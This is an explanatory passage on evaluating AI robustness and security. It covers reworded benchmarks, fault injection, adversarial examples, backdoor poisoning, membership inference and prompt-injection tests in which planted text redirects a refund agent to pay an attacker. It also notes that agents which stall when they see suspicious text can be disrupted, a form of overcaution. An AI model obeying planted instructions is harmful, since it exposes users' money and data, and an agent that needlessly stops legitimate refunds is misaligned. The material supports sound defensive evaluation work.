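Romanou and colleagues tested whether larger and newer models still had the problem. They changed the questions in widely used benchmarks in four ways: altering words, for example with typos; adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question; adding context, such as a persona; and paraphrasing. The table gives the drop in score from the original questions to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

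| Model | Altered words | Added characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The two commercial models handled added characters much better than the small Llama model, but altered words still caused substantial drops in their performance. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, and both commercial models now have successors. Rabanser and colleagues found generally modest improvements in robustness to rewording among the latest models.

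Paraphrases had little effect on most of the models, possibly because GPT-4o wrote them and its standardised language may be easier for other models to understand than a person's. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, however, paraphrases caused larger drops than superficial changes on all three data sets. An airline would learn more from testing with its own customers' messages than with either set of paraphrases.

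Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Chance alone can reorder models with similar scores, so this figure needs to be compared with how often the ranking changes across repeated runs of the original questions.

The same problem affects their main measure, the brittleness score. They record whether a model answers each question correctly under each change, then split the variance of these results into two parts. D is the variance between questions, which reflects differences in difficulty. P is the average variance within a question, which arises when the model answers it correctly under some changes but not others.

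brittleness = P / (D + P)

For some models, this came to about one half. But each variant had only one run, so P also includes the random variation between identical runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound can be very loose. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time, whatever the wording, has no real variation between tasks, so with many variants its brittleness score would be close to 100%. An evaluator could subtract the variation due to chance by running each variant several times.

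### Changing an agent's tools and data

For agents, an evaluator can also change the tools and data around the task. Rabanser and colleagues test three kinds of change, alongside five baseline runs of each task:

- For wording, GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task's instructions.
- For the environment, the evaluators change naming conventions, data formats and the format of the tools' responses. A tool's inputs might have new names, for example.
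- For faults, they make tools fail with a fixed probability of 20%, using errors in the service, in authentication and in the tool calls themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a capped accuracy ratio for each kind of change and average the three ratios into an overall robustness score. Most models score close to the maximum on faults and changes to the environment, so these two parts of the test hardly distinguish between models. Harder versions are possible, since real databases can change in many more ways at once. They recommend benchmarks in which an evaluator can set the fault rate or rename fields, instead of using one fixed set of variants.

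Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how a system copes. For software services, engineers developed it into chaos engineering, which Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, traces to Netflix's practice of causing failures in its own live systems. ReliabilityBench applies the idea to agents that book meetings and flights, answer support requests and handle online orders. Software between the agent and its tools sometimes replaces a tool's normal response with an error or with incomplete or outdated data.

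When the fault rate applies to each tool call, an agent that makes more calls is more likely to encounter a fault. With a 20% chance of a fault per call, an agent that makes one call encounters a fault in 20% of its runs, while an agent that makes five calls encounters at least one in 67%. Part of the difference in results between two agents could therefore come from the number of calls they make.

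Faults also differ in what a good agent can do about them. After a timeout or a temporary request limit, it can wait and try again. If the airline's payment service has suspended the account, no retry will work, and the agent should tell the customer that it can't complete the refund. An evaluator who checks only whether the refund went through would mark that response as a failure, so such faults need their own definition of a correct result.

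A timeout can also occur after the tool has done its work. If the payment service sends the refund but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again without checking will pay twice. ReliabilityBench doesn't test this case. When it injects a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so a retry is always safe. A test for the refund agent should include both kinds of timeout and check the database for duplicate payments.

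### ReliabilityBench's results

Gupta's grading method comes from metamorphic testing, in which software testers change an input and check that the output changes as expected. Under most of the changes in ReliabilityBench, the agent should still leave the database in an equally acceptable final state. For the request "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob", a program checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, whatever steps the agent takes and however it words its reply.

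The benchmark changes the request at two levels. The light level replaces words with synonyms, reorders the conditions and changes date formats. The medium level also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases the request and includes corrections partway through. Some of these changes preserve the task only if the agent has the right information. If a date is replaced with "tomorrow", for example, the agent must be able to find out what day it is.

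Gupta tested two 2024 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, with two runs under each set of conditions. Each model ran in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Reflexion also makes the model review its failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original requests to 88.1% (141 of 160) at the medium level. A drop is plausible, and GPT-4o showed a similar one, but all the runs come from the same 20 tasks, so the size of the effect on other tasks is very uncertain.

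The comparison of different faults rests on even less evidence. Gupta concludes that limits on the number of requests did the most damage, because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with these limits alone and in 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. This difference of two runs, or 2.5 percentage points, could easily be due to chance, so it is also weak support for the suggestion that a variety of faults helps agents adapt.

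ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This agrees with Gupta's argument that simpler scaffolds handle faults better, although the difference could again be due to chance. Gupta also advises developers to expect 70–80% success in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but an experiment with simulated tools can't establish such a general rule. All 1,280 runs cost less than $10 in total, which does show that fault testing can be cheap.

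### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study from Google, combines repeated runs with variants in one measure. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. The correct answer can therefore differ within a family. The test covers more than rewording because a model has to solve several closely related tasks.

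The main measure is family pass^4, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, averaged over families. If the attempts are independent and the success rates on the four questions are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the value for one family is

(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

So a model needs 16 correct answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues evaluated 18 models, with six attempts at each question. The models had no web search and couldn't run code. The table gives the results for the five models with the highest family pass^4 and the range for all 18.

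| Measure | Top five models | All 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 96% to 98% | – |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% | 18.6% to 92.4% |
| Family pass@4 minus family pass^4 | 7.6 to 19.5 points | 7.6 to 80.1 points |

Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a family when it gets several attempts. The top five models all scored 100%, so the measure no longer distinguishes between them.

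GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. If it had had the same 97.8% chance on every question, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual figure is much higher because its mistakes cluster in a small number of families. A user could therefore avoid many failures by identifying the kinds of question that cause them.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounting objects. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). These figures imply that the models failed questions with images at about twice the rate of text-only questions, or more. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual questions.

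Kelly and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families. With 136 families, small differences in rank remain uncertain. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The standard error of each score could be as high as three or four points, so an unpaired comparison wouldn't establish which model is better, though a paired comparison by family might.

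People also make mistakes when they attempt these questions once. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average accuracy was 90.8%, below that of the top models. A person who made independent mistakes at that rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. This is not a real human score for family pass^4, because people's mistakes probably cluster too, and people might do better if they checked their work. Still, a model that scores below 100% is not necessarily worse than people.

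### Selecting questions that models had failed

Kelly and colleagues identified 23 basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out, along with other examples, then wrote new seed questions for each. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge and likely to make a wrong answer look absurd.

Each candidate question also had to draw at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four by each of five models: two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This process produced 321 seed questions, and the final benchmark has families for 20 of the 23 skills.

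Selecting questions this way raises the failure rate above that of easy questions in general. Suppose an author writes 1,000 candidate questions, and every model has a 99% success rate on 900 easier ones and a 90% success rate on 100 harder ones. The average failure rate is 1.9%. Each easier question has an 18% chance of causing at least one failure in 20 attempts, compared with 88% for each harder question. The benchmark would therefore keep about 164 of the easier questions and 88 of the harder ones, with an average failure rate of 4.1%.

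A model that scores 97% on Humanity's First Exam could therefore get far fewer than 3% of everyday questions wrong. Estimating the real rate would require a random sample of the questions people actually ask. The selection still suited the benchmark's purpose, since questions that every model always answers correctly can't help identify the remaining failures.

The choice of the five models could also affect the ranking. Only one was from OpenAI, so the process had more chances to find questions that are difficult for Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models inherit weaknesses from earlier ones by the same company, this would give OpenAI's models an advantage. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Kelly and colleagues could check by comparing the ranking on questions that only Google's models failed with the ranking on those that only Anthropic's or OpenAI's failed.

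Comparing models' accuracy on the seeds and their variants would also be useful. The seeds had to cause a failure, and some may have done so only because of one unlucky answer. If models do better on the variants, the seeds are probably harder than other questions of the same kind.

The selection could also hide some failures. A question that all five models answered correctly 20 times out of 20 never entered the benchmark, even if a later model would get it wrong. Google is running a public competition to find more questions that current models fail, which could help fill this gap, but failure rates on questions chosen this way will again be higher than in ordinary use.

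## Testing security against an attacker who adapts

The result of a security test depends on how much the attacker knows and can do, so the evaluator first writes a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

### Writing a threat model

Suppose the airline pays compensation for damaged suitcases and uses an image classifier to check the photographs that customers send. A threat model for fraudulent claims could look like this:

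| Part | Assumption about the fraudster |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a photograph of an intact suitcase labelled "damaged" |
| Knowledge | Knows how the classifier and its defences work |
| Access | Can send photographs and see whether the airline accepts each claim |
| Budget | Can make ten claims, with changes to the image too small for staff to notice |

If each claim has an independent 5% chance of fooling the classifier, a fraudster who submits ten claims has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker's goal determines which errors count. A fraudster gains nothing when the classifier labels a damaged suitcase as intact, so the evaluator should leave those errors out of the attack success rate.

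Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible or trivial to disprove. If the airline says only that its classifier is secure, a critic could reply that someone with access to the server could replace the whole model. Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to respect the stated limits. A researcher who fools a classifier with larger changes than its developers allowed for has learned something useful, but hasn't shown that the developers' claim was wrong.

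Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because developers can't count on keeping the design of a defence secret. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, and keep only the key secret. A system that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

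### Outputs, training data and confidentiality

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, divides attacks on predictive systems such as the suitcase classifier into three main classes. Each class needs its own measure.

| Target | Name | Example | What the evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Evasion | A fraudster alters a photograph | Accuracy under the worst allowed change |
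| Training data | Poisoning | A fraudster plants misleading photographs that the airline later uses for training | Errors on the inputs the attacker cares about, after training on tampered data |
| Confidentiality | Privacy attack | Someone works out whether a customer's photograph was in the training data | Share of records identified with very few false alarms |

For systems that generate text or images, the classification also includes misuse, where a user tries to get around the developer's restrictions. Prompt injection can both change an agent's outputs and expose the data it handles.

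Ordinary accuracy usually reveals poisoning that damages the whole model, because the score falls sharply, but it can miss poisoning with a narrower aim. In a backdoor attack, the tampered examples teach the model to make a mistake only when an input contains a particular pattern, so test images without the pattern don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker's budget here is mainly the share of the training data they control, which can be large if a system keeps learning from what the public sends it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts around 2016 to mislead Gmail's spam filter this way by sending millions of emails.

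### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the standard measure of how well a classifier withstands evasion attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. The attacker is also allowed to leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

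A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People still recognise the picture, so its correct label stays the same.

Nobody can check all the allowed changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and most can take 17 settings within the limit, so one image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions. Testing a random sample doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

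Evaluators therefore estimate both an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the upper bound, they run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. If the attack succeeds, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. The share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy.

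From below, they look for a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change can make the label wrong. A missing proof is also inconclusive, because the classifier may be robust on an image even though the method can't prove it. The share of images with a certificate is therefore a lower bound:

share proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share still correct under attack

One model on RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues created, has both figures. Its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 44.73%. Under attack its accuracy falls to 32.64%, and its developers proved robustness for 32.24%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the results divide as follows:

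| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 5,527 |
| Correct at first, but wrong under attack | 1,209 |
| Correct under attack, but without a proof | 40 |
| Proved robust | 3,224 |

Only 40 images are unresolved, so the true robust accuracy on this test set lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. Stronger attacks could lower the upper bound and better proofs could raise the lower one, but the two bounds cannot cross.

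The bounds are this close partly because the developers trained the model to be easy to verify, and its low ordinary accuracy shows how much accuracy such training can sacrifice. The gap is much wider for most models. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on their leaderboard because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not designed to be certified.

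A certificate also applies only to the image it was calculated for, so an evaluator predicting robust accuracy on new images still has to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 images and a score of about 32%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the two bounds.

### Defences that passed their tests and then failed

Many published defences have looked secure only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Attacks on image classifiers usually search for changes to an image that cause mistakes by using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. If a defence makes the gradient misleading or impossible to calculate, the search goes wrong, but the harmful changes still exist and another method may find them.

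Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their methods withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven depended on unusable gradients. New attacks that stayed within each paper's own threat model completely bypassed six of these and partly bypassed the seventh.

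Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six defences and to 55% for the seventh. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the developers had proposed combining theirs with a second method called adversarial training.

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. It was also the basis of the two defences that did not depend on unusable gradients. The better-known of the two, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 tests. RobustBench now lists a model trained this way at 44.04%, so the earlier estimate was only slightly too high.

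The developers of the failed defences had tested them mostly with attacks that worked well on other models. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tune existing attacks to existing defences, so these attacks can easily fail against a new defence because of problems that an informed attacker could fix. They argue that developers have to test against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs the attack around it. Developers then have to put as much effort into breaking a defence as they put into building it.

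Testing security against an attacker who adapts is difficult partly because, as Athalye and colleagues note, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Outside testers can help, but they need access to the defence. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release their code and trained models.

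Several simple checks can show that an attack is not working properly:

- Allowing larger changes should make the attack succeed more often.
- With no limit on the changes, it should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one.
- Random changes should not find failures that a directed search misses.

If an attack fails any of these checks, the evaluator should improve it before drawing conclusions about the defence. An attack that passes them all may still be too weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had begun to treat a similar list of five warning signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with unusable gradients show none of them.

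Defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one review in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images and another in which 13 defences were bypassed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

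### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their scores aren't comparable, so researchers also need a standard test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without manual tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients in different ways. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it can still work when the gradients are misleading.

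AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images where the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, because different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, one attack fools it on 40 of them, another fools it on 35, and 15 images are in both groups. The classifier keeps 60 correct labels under the first attack and 65 under the second, an average of 62.5. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image will leave only 40 correct.

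Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as the standard test on RobustBench. They run it themselves on every submitted model and publish the result next to the model's ordinary accuracy. If anyone finds an attack that lowers a model's score further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy. AutoAttack also warns when its result may be unreliable, so researchers know where to try an adaptive attack.

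The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices when labelling an image, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. All three can make standard attacks fail without becoming much harder to fool. Croce and colleagues concede that these rules could bias the leaderboard because they might exclude a good defence. The researchers plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests become available. Random choices also complicate the definition of robust accuracy, because the same image can get different labels in different runs.

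In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. A model with standard training had a robust accuracy of zero and an ordinary accuracy of 94.78%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best score rose from about 44% with the 2018 version of adversarial training to 66.56% in March 2021, but the current best model, from 2024, scores only seven points higher. Its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images, but an attacker can still cause a mistake on at least one in five of the images it normally labels correctly.

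The second-placed models show why a standard test still needs adaptive attacks:

| Test | Model in second place | AutoAttack alone | Best known robust accuracy | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

With AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would rank first on both leaderboards. An attack adapted to its design lowered both scores by more than two points and put it in second place. Further down the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, larger corrections lowered one model's score from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Scores that no one has tried to lower with an adaptive attack could therefore be too high.

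The leaderboard includes ordinary accuracy because making a model robust can reduce it. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and do little damage, a defense may not be worth any loss of accuracy on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones and found that this loss has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, the model with standard training is 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the most robust model on normal images, but the robust model is up to 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of images. Even if a new attack cut its accuracy on attacked images to 50%, that threshold would rise only to about 2.2%.

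These scores apply only to attackers who make very small changes. The suitcase fraudster could crop the photograph, change the lighting or send a picture of someone else's suitcase. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of calculating the best change to each pixel.

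Carlini and colleagues agree that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but they defend it as a minimum requirement because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. A high score doesn't show that the airline's classifier is safe from fraud, so the airline would need a separate test with the changes its customers can make.

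### Measuring attacks on confidentiality

Averages can also mislead when the attacker wants information. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on records of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal that they have the disease.

In the usual test, the evaluator trains a model on a random half of a data set, then shows records from both halves to the attacker, who guesses which ones the model was trained on. For years, researchers mostly judged such attacks by their average accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

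Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain the problem with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, because

0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%

Attack B is practically useless, but if the training data came from a million people, Attack A would expose 1,000 of them.

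They recommend reporting the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate instead. The hit rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records. An attacker can usually lower both rates by labeling a record as training data only when the evidence is strong.

Carlini and colleagues compared several attacks on the same kind of CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows four of them, including their own attack, LiRA.

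| Attack | Average accuracy | Hit rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One error threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Threshold adjusted for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Judges only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first three attacks rank in the opposite order by hit rate as by average accuracy. The single-threshold attack relies on a model making smaller errors on records it has trained on. But some images are easy for any model, so a small error is weak evidence that the model trained on the image. Of the 1% of images that this attack most confidently labelled as training images, only 48% were. Its above-average accuracy came from recognising images that the model had not trained on, which does little harm to anyone's privacy. LiRA accounts for easy images by comparing the model's confidence with that of other models, some trained with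 the record and some without.

A low false-alarm rate matters even more when few of the candidates are in the training data. Suppose the hospital's model used records from 1,000 patients, an attacker checks 100,000 people including all of those patients, and LiRA works as well as it did on CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the attacker would correctly identify 84 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people, so most of the people flagged would not be in the training data. At a 0.001% false-alarm rate, LiRA's hit rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.2%, so the attacker would correctly identify 22 patients and wrongly flag about one other person.

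Such low rates are hard to measure. CIFAR-10 provided 25,000 images outside the training half, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, an attack would wrongly flag an image as training data about once every four tests. Carlini and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, which gives only two or three expected false alarms in total. They also trained 256 comparison models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that this kind of test often requires training too many models to be practical for those that process sequences such as text.

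As with robust accuracy, testing by attack gives only a one-sided bound. The model leaks at least as much as the attack reveals, and a stronger attack could reveal more. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), for example, reports a hit rate more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks when false alarms are rare. A model that did well in an earlier audit could therefore leak more than its auditors found.

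A bound on the other side can come from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. In its original form, with a privacy parameter ε, it implies that

hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the hit rate can't exceed 0.27% if ε is 1, or about 15% if ε is 5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually lowers accuracy, so developers often choose large values. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census statistics as an example, which used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the formula would allow a hit rate of 100%. The actual leakage may be far smaller, so they recommend testing with attacks as well as calculating the guarantee.

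To estimate the false-alarm rate, someone outside the company that developed a model needs records that resemble the training data but were not part of it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders can't make this estimate for large commercial models, because they don't know what the training data were or how the developer selected them. A high score for someone's novel could mean that the model trained on it, or only that the novel is easy to predict.

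The paper allows three exceptions: watermarked data, attacks that extract the training data itself, and random records planted in advance, known as canaries. To plant a canary, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings of text, pick one at random and put it on its website. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the publisher has good evidence that the model trained on it. Without such training, the chosen string would rank first one time in 1,000, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%.

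## Testing AI agents against prompt injection

An AI agent that reads emails, web pages or documents from strangers may obey instructions planted in them. To measure this risk, an evaluator plants instructions in a copy of the agent's environment, gives the agent an ordinary task, and checks whether it completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

### Why planted text can redirect an agent

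A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the output of its tools as one body of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data in that text. If the airline's refund agent opens a cancellation notice that contains a sentence about paying another card, it may treat that sentence as an instruction. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem, in which software fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

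Researchers often call these attacks indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's rules in the conversation.

The harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

| What the refund agent can do | Worst result if it obeys planted text |
|---|---|
| Read one customer's booking and reply to that customer | Gives the customer false information |
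| Refund the card used for the booking | Pays a refund that the policy forbids |
| Refund any card | Pays the attacker |
| Read all bookings and email any address | Sends every customer's records to the attacker |

The model may be equally likely to obey the planted text in all four cases, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a list of what the agent can do.

### Building a test case

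AgentDojo is a widely used framework for these tests. An evaluator builds each test case in five steps:

1. Set up an environment with tools and realistic data, such as an inbox or a bank account.
2. Choose a user task and write a program that checks whether the agent has completed it.
3. Choose an attacker's goal and write a second program that checks whether the attacker has achieved it.
4. Put the attack text somewhere that an outsider could write and the agent will read.
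5. Run the agent and apply both checks to the final state of the environment.

For the refund agent, the user task is to refund order 12345, and the attacker's goal is to have a payment sent to a different card. The programs check the payment records for a refund to the customer's card and for a payment to any other card.

Where the attack is placed matters because an agent that never opens the cancellation notice will seem to resist it. AgentDojo stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which helps the evaluator find data that the agent has to read. The amount of text the attacker controls may matter too. GPT-4o obeyed the attacker in 92% of AgentDojo's cases based on Slack, a messaging service. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the rate was this high because attackers controlled much of what the Slack tools returned.

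Debenedetti and colleagues grade the runs with programs rather than a language model, because planted text that fools the agent could also fool a model grading it. They pair each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
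| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Because the 629 cases share 97 user tasks and only 27 attacker's goals, they provide less information than 629 unrelated cases would.

A failed attack is evidence of security only if the agent could have done what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful baseline, in which the evaluator gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete that request, the attack may have failed only because the agent lacked the skill.

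The attacker's goal also needs a sensible definition of success. One goal in the travel environment was to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate was zero. Leaking the information would harm the user even if the agent didn't book the hotel, so this definition of success can miss harmful attacks.

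### Usefulness and attack success

AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Usefulness without attack (benign utility) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack (utility under attack) is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

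The table compares four invented refund agents to show why an evaluator needs all of these measures. The last column is the share of attacked cases in which neither the customer nor the attacker got what they wanted.

| Agent | Useful without attack | Useful under attack | Attack success rate | Neither succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stops when it notices planted text | 85% | 10% | 2% | 88% |
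| Ignores planted text and continues | 85% | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Often obeys planted text | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The agent that does nothing has the lowest attack success rate but is useless. The agent that often obeys planted text is the most useful without an attack, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it first. The two agents in the middle differ only in their usefulness under attack. An attacker could disrupt the airline by adding suspicious text to every notice, because one of these two agents would then stop processing most refunds.

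Reco, a security company, found a similar difference in tests of real models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what was wrong and declined. These rates don't measure usefulness under attack, which is how often a model completes a legitimate task in the same conversation as the attack.

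A defence can also lower the attack success rate but make the agent less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues added a detector that stopped GPT-4o whenever a tool's output looked like an attack. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Many of the other defences made the agent more useful when it wasn't under attack, perhaps because they emphasised the user's original request more. With every defence they tried, attacks still made the agent 15–20% less useful.

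### How the counting rule changes the result

The same attempts can produce very different attack success rates, depending on how the rate is calculated. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where a scenario is one user task combined with one attacker's goal. This second rate is the attacker's equivalent of pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability h, it equals 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ.

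At a rate of 1% per attempt, the attacker's chance of at least one success grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The formula applies to one scenario at a time, so it can be badly wrong when applied to an average rate over many scenarios. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker will succeed at least once in about 63% of the scenarios. If the attack always works in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds in only 1% of the scenarios, even after 100 attempts at each.

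Repeated attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who sees the agent's response can improve the next attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Attackers can also share what works. But the airline may notice the first few attempts and block the sender.

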